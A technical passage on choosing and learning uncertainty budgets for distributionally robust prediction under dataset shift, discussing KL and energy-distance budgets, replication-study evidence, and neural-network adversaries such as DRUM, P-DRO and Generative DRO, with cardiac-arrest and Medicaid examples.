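Kostin and colleagues found the same pattern in single-cell gene activity data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others, training on unaltered cells and on cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene suppressed, anchor regression was among the best methods. Once some test cells had a different gene suppressed, it did worse than least squares. The predictor designed for unknown directions did better than both, and its lead grew with the share of such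 cells.

Target covariates help because they show which directions are new and how far the target has moved along them. But they don't determine C, the limit on the unknown coefficients, and without such a limit the worst-case error is infinite for every predictor.

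## How large the budget should be

A budget of zero leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged, and a larger one usually moves it. If the source's conditional distribution also holds in the target, the expected squared error rises by the square of the distance moved, so small moves add little error. For patients with a 20% recovery rate, predicting 24% instead of 20% raises the expected squared error from 0.160 to 0.162. Predicting 50% raises it to 0.25.

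At some point, increasing the budget stops changing the predictions. If a KL budget limits the shift in these patients' outcomes and the objective is squared error, the robust prediction reaches 50% at δ = 0.223 and stays there as the budget grows. When the adversary can change only A, the predictions stop changing once no patients remain to shift, as in the binary example. An analyst can find this ceiling from source data alone, but those data don't determine how far below it the budget should be.

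### What a small KL budget does

Fix a predictor and let ℓ be its loss. The worst case under a KL budget weights each observation in proportion to exp(tℓ), where t controls how strongly the weights favour large losses. For small t, this reweighting raises the mean loss by about t·Var(ℓ) and uses up about t²·Var(ℓ)/2 of the budget. Setting the amount used equal to δ gives t = √(2δ/Var(ℓ)), and therefore

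$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\delta} E_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)} .$$

For the patients with a 20% recovery rate and a prediction of 20%, the squared error is 0.64 for those who recover and 0.04 for the others, so the mean loss is 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.24. At δ = 0.061, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.349 × 0.24 = 0.244. The exact value is 0.250, which the adversary reaches by raising the recovery rate to 35%.

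| δ | Approximate worst-case loss | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| 0.061 | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The approximation breaks down in the last row. The loss cannot exceed 0.64, and the adversary reaches that maximum at δ = 1.61 by making recovery certain.

The extra loss grows with the square root of δ, so setting δ four times too high only doubles it. But even a small budget of δ = 0.01 raises this prediction's worst-case loss by about a fifth.

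### Why budgets in different divergences don't convert

Suppose an analyst wants to allow for recovery becoming 1.75 times as common as in the source. The budget this requires depends on the divergence, and for two of the three divergences below it also depends on how common recovery was to begin with:

| Recovery rate, source → target | Γ | KL divergence | Energy distance between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
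| 20% → 35% | 1.75 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| 5% → 8.75% | 1.75 | 0.012 | 0.0028 |
| 1% → 1.75% | 1.75 | 0.0023 | 0.00011 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of 26 from the top row to the bottom, while the energy distance falls by a factor of 400, so no constant factor converts one into the other. An analyst who switches divergence but keeps δ = 0.1 is making a different assumption.

The scale of the variables matters too. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, chooses KL divergence partly because it stays the same under any invertible transformation of the covariates. Replacing income with its logarithm leaves the KL divergence between two populations unchanged but changes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Energy distance has the same weakness. Standardising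 A removes only the effect of the units, so the energy distance would still change if an analyst took the logarithm of the epinephrine dose before standardising it.

DRUM has a further complication. Its theory limits the energy distance ℰ, but its algorithm limits the excess of an energy score. For a generator whose draws Ã follow Q, the score is

$$En(Q)=E\|A-\tilde A\|-\tfrac12 E\|\tilde A-\tilde A'\| ,$$

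where A follows the source distribution P. A generator that reproduces the source perfectly scores ½E‖A − A′‖. Subtracting this gives

$$En(Q)-En(P)=E\|A-\tilde A\|-\tfrac12E\|\tilde A-\tilde A'\|-\tfrac12E\|A-A'\|=\tfrac12\,\mathcal E(P,Q).$$

Li and colleagues absorb a constant factor into δ, so their setting of δ = 0.3 for the cardiac-arrest data allows an average energy distance of 0.6.

If the three components of A were independent and normal with standard deviation 1 at every x, an energy distance of 0.6 would let the adversary lower every patient's blood pH by about 1.3 standard deviations. (Mistaking 0.3 for the energy distance itself would give 0.9.) The middle half of the US patients had a pH between 7.02 and 7.29, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the shift would lower the median from 7.18 to about 6.9. A cardiologist can judge whether differences in emergency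 care could plausibly cause such a shift, which they couldn't do from the number 0.3 alone.

### Benchmarks from covariates the analyst can see

The most direct way to choose a budget is to translate possible budgets into such consequences and ask an expert to rule some out. Sahoo and colleagues expect analysts to choose Γ on substantive grounds like these.

An expert may still be unable to judge the effect of an unmeasured variable. One remedy is to pretend that an observed covariate is missing and calculate the conditional shift its absence would cause. Heart rhythm is a good candidate in the cardiac-arrest data. Suppose that in the United States 35% of patients with a shockable rhythm recover, and 7% of the others. These rates are invented, but they roughly reproduce the overall 19.3%. With the same two rates and Singapore's mix of rhythms, 11.9% of patients would recover. For a model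 that ignored rhythm, this would be a conditional shift with Γ = 1.6 and a KL divergence of 0.019. The calculation requires source outcomes and target covariates, but no target outcomes.

The benchmark assumes that the unmeasured differences matter no more than the measured one, but in this example they mattered more. Singapore's actual recovery rate was 3.1%. If rhythm were the only shared covariate that mattered, moving from 11.9% to that rate would require a Γ of at least 3.8 and an average KL divergence of at least 0.051. Budgets of 1.6 for Γ and 0.019 for the divergence would have excluded the real target, even though rhythm differs more between the two registries than any other shared covariate.

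### The smallest budget that overturns a conclusion

Spini avoids choosing a budget by asking how large a shift would have to be to change a conclusion. The data come from a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave some uninsured adults the option of joining Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The offer reduced the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. Spini looks for the closest population, in KL divergence, in which the average effect would be zero. Reweighting the participants in proportion to exp(−λτ(x)) gives this population, where τ(x) is the effect for people with covariates x and λ is chosen to make the average effect zero. The population's divergence from the original one, δ\*, measures how robust the conclusion is.

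δ\* is 0.327 for out-of-pocket expenses, 0.424 for the increase in outpatient visits and only 0.054 for the increase in prescriptions. For comparison, Spini used census data on race, sex, age, education and urban residence to calculate how far the eligible population of each US state lies from the lottery participants. The distance is 0.127 for Oregon, 0.184 for Texas, 0.360 for California and 1.61 for Vermont. Oregon's distance exceeds the δ\* for prescriptions, so that conclusion is not guaranteed even in the state where the experiment took place.

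Spini assumes that the effect at each x is the same everywhere and that only the distribution of the covariates shifts. But the sixth covariate, smoking, is missing from the census data, which creates the same problem as blood pH in Singapore. The KL divergence again splits into two parts, one for the five observed covariates and one for smoking given those five. Nobody can calculate the second part, so Spini expresses it as a share of the first. If the second part is zero, 24 states are close enough to guarantee the conclusion about out-of-pocket expenses. The number falls to 19 if the second part is 20% of the first, and to three (Oregon, Washington and Colorado) if the two parts are equal.

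These counts use the point estimate of δ\*, which has a standard error of 0.102. Spini recommends a lower confidence limit, because overestimating δ\* overstates robustness. The one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.159. At that limit, only the same three states qualify, even if smoking contributes nothing.

A hospital can use the same idea when a prediction informs a decision. Suppose it offers an aggressive treatment to patients whose chance of recovery is above 10%. For patients with a 20% chance in the source, the smallest conditional shift that would reverse the decision has a KL divergence of 0.037, or Γ = 2. For patients with a 12% chance, a KL divergence of 0.002 is enough. A quick way to estimate these divergences is the variance approximation, which divides the squared distance to the threshold by twice the variance and gives 0.1²/(2 × 0.16) = 0.031 for the patients at 20%. The hospital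 can then see which decisions a small shift would reverse without choosing a budget, though it gets no new predictions for those cases.

### What labelled data can and cannot settle

We can learn a lot from a few outcomes from the target. If a recovery rate has fallen from 20% to 7.5%, for example, outcomes for about 65 such patients give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. Li and colleagues used target outcomes to choose the budget for the cardiac-arrest data. They tried δ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and chose 0.3 and the other settings together because that combination gave the lowest Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) on a small labelled subset from Singapore.

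At Singapore's recovery rate, 500 patients include only about 15 good outcomes, so a small subset can only roughly distinguish the three budgets. A hospital with enough outcomes to choose δ well could also use them to correct the predictions directly.

Without target outcomes, it is tempting to choose δ as one would choose any other setting, by checking predictions on held-out source data. This can't work. Let m₀(x) be the source's conditional mean and m_δ(x) the robust prediction. On source data, the expected error is

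$$E_P\big[(Y-m_\delta(X))^2\big]=E_P\big[(Y-m_0(X))^2\big]+E_P\big[(m_\delta(X)-m_0(X))^2\big].$$

The second term is zero at δ = 0 and positive whenever robustness changes the predictions. With enough validation data, the best-scoring budget is therefore zero, or the smallest value tried, regardless of the target. For the patients whose recovery rate falls from 20% in the source to 7.5% in the target, predicting 7.5% has an error of 0.176 on source data, compared with 0.160 for predicting 20%. On target data, predicting 7.5% is better, with an error of 0.069 compared with 0.085.

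Li and colleagues still used source validation to choose the budget in their simulations. Several of the methods they compared with DRUM combine imputed target outcomes with a robust loss, whose budget could range from 0.25 to 1.5. Validation almost always gave 0.25. They take this to mean that the robust loss brought negligible benefit, but source validation would have led to the smallest budget even if the benefit in the target had been large.

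The same procedure chose δ = 0.3 for DRUM, the largest of the three candidates (0.15, 0.2 and 0.3). The formula doesn't account for this choice. It presumably reflects errors in the fitted networks or chance variation in training, neither of which depends on the target. Li and colleagues then kept δ fixed while they varied the scale of A's dependence on X in the test populations from 0.6 to 1.6. The simulated and medical data have the same δ only by coincidence, because the simulated A had five components with a residual standard deviation of 0.8, while the medical A had three standardised ones.

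### Evidence from replication projects

The methods so far assume that the analyst should guard against the worst shift of a given size. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin and colleagues argue that many real shifts are far from the worst case, and that the observed shift in the covariates can predict the size of the unobserved shift in the conditional distribution. Their evidence comes from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project tested each of ten hypotheses about moral judgement at up to 17 sites. Many Labs 1 repeated classic experiments, such as tests of anchoring and of gain and loss framing, at 36 sites. Jin and colleagues treated every ordered pair of sites as a source and a target, hid the target's outcomes, and tried to predict its result.

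Let φ be the quantity whose average is the effect under study. (When the aim is to estimate an average outcome, φ is just Y.) Let φ_P(X) be its expected value given X in the source. The two measures of shift are

$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\big|E_Q[\varphi-\varphi_P(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\varphi-\varphi_P(X))},\qquad
t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{(E_Q[X_l]-E_P[X_l])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_l)}} .$$

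The conditional measure, t_{Y|X}, is the part of the change in the effect that covariates don't explain, divided by the variation they don't explain. The covariate measure, t_X, is a typical difference in covariate means, measured in standard deviations.

For most pairs of sites, t_X was larger than t_{Y|X}. Both tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. Without standardisation, the conditional shift was usually larger than the covariate shift, and the size of one was little help in predicting the other. The covariates in these experiments explained little of the variation in outcomes, so a conditional shift of even a modest number of standard deviations could change the result more than the whole covariate shift did. Finding a larger t_X is therefore compatible with the evidence that conditional shift causes most of the damage.

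Jin and colleagues turn the pattern into a prediction interval. They adjust the source estimate for the covariate shift, then extend it in both directions by t_X times the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X). In the main comparison, they set this against three alternatives, aiming for 95% coverage:

- Intervals that assume no shift at all covered the target's result too rarely.
- Intervals based on t_X reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses.
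- Worst-case intervals under a KL budget also reached it, but were much wider.
- "Oracle" intervals used the actual ratios between the two shifts at all pairs of sites, and served as an ideal.

Intervals that assume only covariate shift also covered too rarely, sometimes less often than those that ignore shift. When the researchers estimated the usual ratio of the two shifts from other hypotheses, coverage stayed close to 95% and the widths were close to ideal.

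The comparison isn't entirely fair to the worst-case method. Jin and colleagues set the worst-case budget at the 99th percentile of the KL divergences they estimated between pairs of sites. Many Labs 1 had roughly 175 participants per site, and KL estimates from samples that small are noisy, so the 99th percentile probably reflects estimation error as well as real shifts. On the other hand, in the main comparison they used target outcomes to set this budget, which no analyst could do in practice. They also left out some of the uncertainty, and say a rigorous version would be even wider.

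### Why random shifts do less harm

The main reason for the difference in width would remain even with a better-chosen percentile. Jin and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the population is changed by chance, not by an adversary. The model divides people into many small groups of equal size, based on observed and unobserved characteristics, and multiplies each group's share by an independent random weight. This could describe laboratories that try to follow the same protocol but deviate from it in many small ways.

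Suppose there are 100 groups and the weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The KL divergence of the new population from the old one is about 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Most of the changes cancel, so the mean outcome typically moves by 0.2/√100 = 0.02 standard deviations. The variance approximation implies that an adversary with the same KL budget could move it by √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations, which is ten times as far. The gap grows with more groups. A KL budget can therefore match the size of past shifts accurately and still greatly overstate their effect on any particular average.

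The model also implies that every standardised average moves by a similar amount, so covariates can indicate the size of the conditional shift. Another reason for the conditional shift to be smaller in the replication projects is that the experimenters fixed the probability of treatment, so part of the variation in φ could not shift.

Prediction usually lacks this advantage. If nothing is fixed, the two standardised shifts are about equally large on average under the model. With many covariates, t_X would then exceed t_{Y|X} only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval would have to be about twice as wide. For the US and Singapore registries, the five shared covariates give t_X = 0.25, and the standard deviation of the outcome is at most 0.39. The rule from the replication projects would allow the recovery rate to differ from the reweighted US rate by about 10 percentage points, and the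 doubled version would allow almost 20, which hardly constrains a rate that starts at 19.3%. The interval also applies only to the population's average and doesn't show how to change the prediction for an individual patient.

### When a shift has a single cause

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like multi-site replications, in which experimenters try to keep conditions the same. They say the random model may not be appropriate when recruitment changes, for example if one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people.

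Defenders of worst-case budgets can add that some changes affect all patients in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Examples are an ambulance service that stops giving a drug, or a laboratory that replaces its pH analyser with one that reads 0.1 too low. If recovery rates in 100 equal groups each moved up or down by 5 points at random, the average would typically move by half a point, whereas a policy that lowered them all by 5 points would lower the average by 5. The covariates may not reveal such a change. A policy can change the care that patients receive without changing their age, sex or heart rhythm, in which case t_X is close to zero and the interval based on it has almost no width. The cardiac-arrest registries look more like these examples than like the replication projects, because recovery was far rarer at all three Asian sites than in the United States. That would be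 an odd result if the changes were independent and random.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the random model to populations that change over time and lets the random weights depend on earlier weights. The paper describes the model as a strong assumption. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) includes a way to check the model against data. If a shift is random, the standardised differences between two populations should follow a normal distribution wider than sampling error alone would produce. Data from a pair of stores fitted this pattern. A single change of policy would more likely leave most differences small and make a few very large. The check can only cover quantities recorded in both populations.

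*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines the two kinds of shift. The source first undergoes a systematic change that the analyst can learn, much like ordinary covariate shift, and then a random change centred on the result. Under this model, weights that match the target's covariates exactly do harm because they also fit the random fluctuations. But a policy that changes outcomes among patients with the same covariates fits neither part of the model, because the analyst can't learn it from the covariates and it doesn't average out. A worst-case budget can allow for such a policy if the analyst has some basis for bounding how large its effect could be. Past differences between sites are a weak basis if none of those sites adopted a similar policy.

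## A neural network as the adversary

Under a Γ or KL budget, the worst case reweights the source's distribution, and a short formula gives the weights. DRUM's worst case has no such formula. For every combination of age, sex, rhythm and the other shared covariates, its adversary must choose a joint distribution of response time, epinephrine dose and blood pH, and all these choices share one limit on the average energy distance. Li and colleagues therefore represent the distribution of A given X by a generator, a neural network that turns X and random noise into values of A, and train it to find the worst case.

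Reweighting source patients would not work well here. The weights must average to 1 at each x, so if only one source patient has a particular x, that patient's weight must be 1 and the adversary can't change anything. Grouping similar patients lets the adversary vary the weights somewhat, but it can still choose only among recorded values of A. Wen and Yang (2026) make this objection to KL budgets in general in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*.

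A generator uses the same parameters for all patients, so it can learn from similar patients. It can also generate values that don't appear in any source record. But the outcome model has to extrapolate to those values, and DRUM's later correction for the outcome model's errors works only where the generated values overlap with the source values.

### DRUM's training procedure

Training begins with an outcome model f̂(x, a), which estimates E[Y | X, A] from the source data. For cardiac arrest, this model is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The outcome model stays fixed while the generator trains.

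The generator g(x, ε) takes the covariates and a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers. It first learns the source's distribution of A given X by engression, a method that Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, introduced for learning whole conditional distributions instead of just means. Engression minimises the same energy score that DRUM uses for its budget: the average distance between the generator's draws and the real values, minus half the average distance between two of its own draws. Suppose that half of the patients with a given x have a pH of 7.0 and half have 7.4. Three possible generators score as follows (lower is better):

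| Generator's draws | Average distance to real pH | Half the average distance between draws | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7.0 or 7.4, equally often | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6.8 or 7.6, equally often | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A generator that always returns 7.2 would tie with the correct one if both were judged only by distance to the real values. Subtracting the distance between the generator's draws rewards the correct amount of spread.

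Many other generative methods need a second network to evaluate the draws, which makes training less stable. The energy score needs only the draws, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise it. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) simulates data for causal studies with engression and also chooses the energy score for its computational simplicity. *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) bounds the distance between the learned and true distributions, separating the error due to the network's limited flexibility from the error due to limited data.

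Engression can also help at covariate values outside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. Above that range, the predictions of ordinary regression networks varied wildly between training runs, while engression stayed accurate for some distance. Their guarantee assumes that noise is added before a monotone function is applied, as in g(X + η), and nobody has checked whether this holds for drug doses or blood pH.

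The adversary starts as a copy of the source generator. Li and colleagues then train its parameters φ, together with a multiplier λ, on the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L(\phi,\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat f\big(X_j,g_\phi(X_j,\epsilon_{jl})\big)\Big)^2+\lambda\big(\Delta En(g_\phi)-\delta\big).$$

The first term runs over the N target patients. For each one, the generator draws L values of A, and the outcome model makes a prediction for each draw. Averaging these predictions and squaring the result estimates the quantity that DRUM's adversary must minimise. In the second term, ΔEn is how much the generator's energy score on source patients exceeds the source generator's, and the multiplier λ sets how heavily this excess is penalised.

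Each round of training makes two updates:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta_\phi\nabla_\phi\mathcal L,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\Delta En-\delta)\}.$$

The update to φ lowers the predictions, the penalty or both. Its gradient passes through the outcome model to the generated values of A and from there to φ. DRUM therefore needs a continuous A, so that a small change in φ produces a small change in A. The update to λ raises the penalty weight when the generator exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise.

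In the earlier example with one binary covariate, a budget of 0.02 on the energy distance corresponds to a budget of 0.01 on the excess score. The adversary uses exactly this budget when λ = 0.72. It exceeds the budget when λ is smaller and leaves some of it unused when λ is larger.

To make a prediction for a new patient, DRUM draws many values of A from the trained generator and averages the outcome model's predictions. The hospital needs to supply only X.

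### Noise in the squared average

The first term of the Lagrangian has a small bias. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of f̂ over the generator's draws for one patient. An average of L independent draws has variance σ²/L, so

$$E\Big[\Big(\frac1L\sum_l \hat f_l\Big)^2\Big]=\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{L}.$$

In the earlier pH example, where 60% of the patients have a 30% chance of recovery and the rest have 5%, the variance is 0.015 and the correct square is 0.04. The expected value is 0.055 with one draw and 0.0415 with ten.

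The adversary can reduce the extra term by making the predictions less variable, which is unrelated to finding the worst case. Suppose that one generator gives every draw a predicted recovery rate of 21%, and another gives half the draws 0% and half 40%. The second has the lower mean, 20%, so the square of its mean is also lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.044. But with eight draws, the second generator's expected score is 0.045, so training would wrongly select the first, whose score stays at 0.044 because its draws don't vary.

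The remedy is to draw two independent sets of values, average the predictions within each set, and multiply the averages:

$$E[\hat m_1\hat m_2]=E[\hat m_1]\,E[\hat m_2]=\mu^2 .$$

Averaging the products of all pairs of different draws is also unbiased and uses the draws more efficiently. Shen and Meinshausen make a similar correction in the energy score, dividing a sum over pairs of m draws by m(m − 1) instead of m². With many draws the bias hardly matters, though removing it takes almost no extra work. The variance of a predicted probability is at most 0.25, so with the L = 256 draws that Li and colleagues use for prediction in their simulations, the extra term is at most 0.001.

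### Language models as adversaries

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) had already trained a neural adversary for text classifiers in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In their method, P-DRO, the adversary is a language model q(x, y) that assigns a probability to each labelled sentence. A KL budget limits how far the joint distribution of sentences and labels can shift.

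Training both sides by gradient steps, with no limit on the adversary, failed even on a toy problem with two groups of points. The average accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 85% to 50%. A KL penalty raised accuracy on the worse group to 58%, but the result varied a lot between runs. Michel and colleagues therefore simplified the adversary's problem. They keep the multiplier on the KL limit fixed at a value τ instead of updating it. For a given classifier with loss ℓ, the worst case is then roughly the source distribution reweighted by exp(ℓ/τ), and they fit the language model to this distribution by minimising

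$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,E_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\log q(X,Y)\big],$$

where Z makes the weights average to 1. This is ordinary language-model training in which badly classified sentences count for more. It also reverses the arguments of the KL divergence, which Michel and colleagues call a rather crude approximation. In the toy problem it raised accuracy on the worse group to 64%, with much less variation.

P-DRO trains the classifier only on real sentences, weighting each by q(x, y)/q₀(x, y), where q₀ is a language model fitted to the source. This keeps generated nonsense out of the training data, but P-DRO can only reweight existing examples and can't introduce unseen values. The language model is used to give similar sentences similar weights.

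Michel and colleagues also needed another way to decide when to stop training, because average validation accuracy favours classifiers that aren't robust. They saved adversaries from different stages of training and scored each classifier by its highest weighted validation loss against any of them, leaving out adversaries that had moved too far from the source. They tested this on film reviews, after adding "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. Accuracy on the worst combination of label and prefix was 0% when they stopped at the best average accuracy, 31% when they used the saved adversaries, and 51% when they used the known groups.

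The table below shows accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. The task in the two tweet datasets is to detect abusive language, and the groups are defined by label and variety of English.

| Method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 (95.1) | 53.2 (69.4) | 19.6 (81.6) |
| KL reweighting without a network | 28.1 (92.5) | 54.1 (70.5) | 17.5 (81.2) |
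| P-DRO | 35.0 (84.2) | 69.1 (69.7) | 30.3 (79.9) |
| Training with known groups | 67.7 (77.9) | 74.5 (65.8) | 55.2 (72.4) |

P-DRO's advantage over plain KL reweighting is convincing on the smaller tweet collection. On film reviews, the advantage is 7 points, but the standard deviation between runs is 9 points and P-DRO loses 8 points of average accuracy. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel (2021) describes a successor that learns the weights directly and needs little tuning. A full generator seems unnecessary if the adversary only reweights the training data.

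Wen and Yang train on the generator's draws, so their adversary can add new values. The adversary is a diffusion model, which turns noise into data in many small steps, and a limit on its training loss keeps it near the source. They trained forecasters on the carbon intensity of electricity in California in 2023–24 and tested them on 14 other combinations of region and year. The average squared error was 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0271 for training with added diffusion draws but no adversary, 0.0259 for P-DRO and 0.0163 for the diffusion adversary. Generated data alone therefore did about as well as P-DRO, and the adversary reduced the error further.

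Their limit is on KL(P ‖ Q) instead of the more usual KL(Q ‖ P), so the adversary can add values but not remove any. The divergence also doesn't depend on how far the added values are from the source's. Moving 5% of the probability to values the source lacks gives a divergence of −log 0.95, or about 0.05, whether those values are slightly unusual or absurd. Only the diffusion model's structure and training loss keep them realistic. With an energy distance, by contrast, more distant values use up more of the limit.

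### Generative DRO

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, published in July, start from a generator that somebody else has trained and that they can only sample. Its draws describe what might happen in a situation x, such as tomorrow's demand for a product, and the analyst has to choose a decision w. Their method, Generative DRO, solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\psi:\;S_\kappa(Q_\psi(\cdot\mid x),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x))\le\rho}\;E_{Y\sim Q_\psi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(w,Y)\big],$$

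where P̂ is the given generator's distribution and Q_ψ is that of a second, adversarial generator. The budget ρ applies at the particular x where the analyst has to decide, not on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that a limit on the average over past situations need not restrict the shift in the current one. Applied to DRUM's problem, their approach would mean training a separate adversary for every kind of patient.

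The Sinkhorn divergence S_κ measures the cost of turning one distribution into the other. Let π be a way of pairing draws from the two distributions, and let c be the cost of moving one draw to its partner. Then

$$OT_\kappa(P,Q)=\min_\pi\;E_\pi[c(Y,Y')]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q),$$

$$S_\kappa(P,Q)=OT_\kappa(P,Q)-\tfrac12OT_\kappa(P,P)-\tfrac12OT_\kappa(Q,Q).$$

The KL term penalizes precise pairings, which makes the cost a smooth function of the draws and so suits it to gradient training. With a very large κ, the best pairing is random, and S_κ becomes half the energy distance if c is the distance between draws. Zhang and colleagues use the squared distance, so they need a smaller κ, because with a very large one S_κ would compare only the means.

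The training resembles DRUM's, with gradient steps on the adversary and updates to a multiplier, followed by a step that improves the decision. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordering stock and on steering a robot past pedestrians. In the table, "free movement" shifts the sampled outcomes directly, without a generator:

| Method | Ordering cost, rare situations (simulated) | Ordering cost, real retail data | Robot collisions in 200 tasks | Robot arrivals in 200 tasks |
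|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 537 | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 541 | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Free movement | 533 | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| Wen and Yang's method | 530 | 1,712 | – | – |
| Generative DRO | 523 | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

On the simulated orders, Generative DRO reduced regret, the extra cost relative to knowing the true distribution, by 60%. It reduced total cost by only 2.5% on those orders and 2.2% on the real data. In the robot tasks, reweighting the original forecasts avoided 8 of the 11 collisions that Generative DRO avoided. The methods differed more clearly in near misses, with 106 without robustness, 90 with reweighting and 55 with Generative DRO.

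The free-movement results are the best argument for a generator. When pedestrians' paths were shifted point by point, the result could be paths that no pedestrian would follow, and the robot took long detours and still collided more often. An adversary that changes blood pH and drug dose independently could likewise produce combinations that no real patient would have. A generator trained on real patients is less likely to do that, at least while it stays close to its starting point.

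### Adversaries with a few named parameters

An adversary can also be much simpler than a neural network. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) ask the analyst to name the mechanisms that might change and describe each change with a few numbers. They use these descriptions to test a finished model, not to train one.

In their example, doctors order a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A model that predicts disease can use whether a doctor ordered the test, so a new testing policy could make its predictions less accurate. To represent a policy change, the analyst adds u₀ to the log-odds of testing for healthy patients and u₁ for sick ones. Setting u₀ = 1 raises testing among healthy patients from 27% to 50%. An adversary limited only by the size of the affected group might test every healthy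 patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. These parameters let the analyst rule this out by limiting how far u₀ and u₁ may differ.

For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function:

$$E_u[\ell]\;\approx\;E_P[\ell]+u^\top b+\tfrac12u^\top Hu .$$

When u adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, b is the average covariance between the loss and the decision to test, among patients with the same disease status. The source data are enough to estimate b and H. Standard algorithms can then reliably find the worst u of a given length, even though the function may have several peaks.

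They applied this to a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic photographs of faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst shift lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and finding it took a hundredth of a second. The result is easy to interpret. In one typical case, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young men who are bald fell from 38% to 21%. The weights of a neural generator can't be interpreted this way, so an analyst has to inspect the samples it generates.

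Named parameters cover only the changes that somebody thought of. A set that allows pH to fall and response times to rise would miss a change in how drug dose depends on pH. Thams and colleagues warn that the computed worst-case loss may then be too low.

### Errors in the learned worst case

DRUM's formula for the robust predictor assumes that the set of distributions within the budget is convex. However, the algorithm searches only the distributions that a network of a given size can produce, and that network may not be able to produce a mixture of two of them. For example, a generator that adds normal noise to a predicted pH can produce a population with pH values centred on 7.0 or on 7.4, but not one split between the two.

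The earlier example of a non-convex set has two kinds of patient, whose recovery rates are either 10% and 50% or 50% and 10%. DRUM's method would choose one of these pairs and calculate a gain of 0.13. If the target has the other pair, the gain is actually −0.03, which is worse than predicting zero for everyone.

A larger generator reduces this risk, because it can use one of its noise inputs to choose at random between two distributions. The set of distributions also doesn't strictly need to be convex, since the argument only requires the set of average predictions to be convex. That holds, for example, if the outcome model is linear in A and the generator can shift each patient's A freely within the budget. The cardiac-arrest generator has a hidden width of 16 and four noise inputs, and its outcome model is nonlinear, so neither point rules out the risk there.

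Even if the set is convex, training may not find the worst distribution in it. The loss is a complicated function of the network's weights, and gradient descent can stop too early or get stuck. Zhang and colleagues say their algorithm generally finds only an approximate stationary point, but their convergence theorems assume it solves the adversary's problem exactly. A weak adversary makes the guarantee look better than it is. In RU regression, by contrast, a badly fitted cut-off overstates the worst-case risk.

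DRUM's settings for the cardiac-arrest data suggest a weak adversary. Li and colleagues trained it for 150 steps, with learning rates of 0.00001 for the generator and 0.0001 for λ. At the start the excess score is 0 and the budget is 0.3, so each step lowers λ by 0.00003. At that rate, 150 steps would lower it by 0.0045. In the binary example λ had to reach 0.72, which would take at least 90,000 steps from zero at this learning rate. Changing δ from 0.1 to 0.5 would change λ by at most 0.006 over the whole run, and δ affects the generator only through λ. The number of steps, the learning rates and the starting value of λ seem to limit this adversary much more than δ does.

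The generator's weights probably didn't move far either. With Adam, the optimiser used in the simulations, 150 steps at this rate change each weight by roughly 0.0015. Li and colleagues report that the worst-case generator's overall distributions of response time, dose and pH stay close to the source's. If the adversary had used its whole budget to lower pH, the change would be easy to see. The adversary could instead use its budget without changing the overall distributions, by exchanging values of A between groups of patients, but it would usually reduce the gain more by lowering everyone's chance of recovery.

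The predictions also suggest that the adversary was weak. Without its bias correction, DRUM predicted a recovery chance below 5% for 33% of the Singapore patients who had poor outcomes, compared with 44% for ordinary training. The share was also lower with DRUM in Japan and Korea. A strong adversary should have raised it, although the comparison is inexact because the two methods use different networks.

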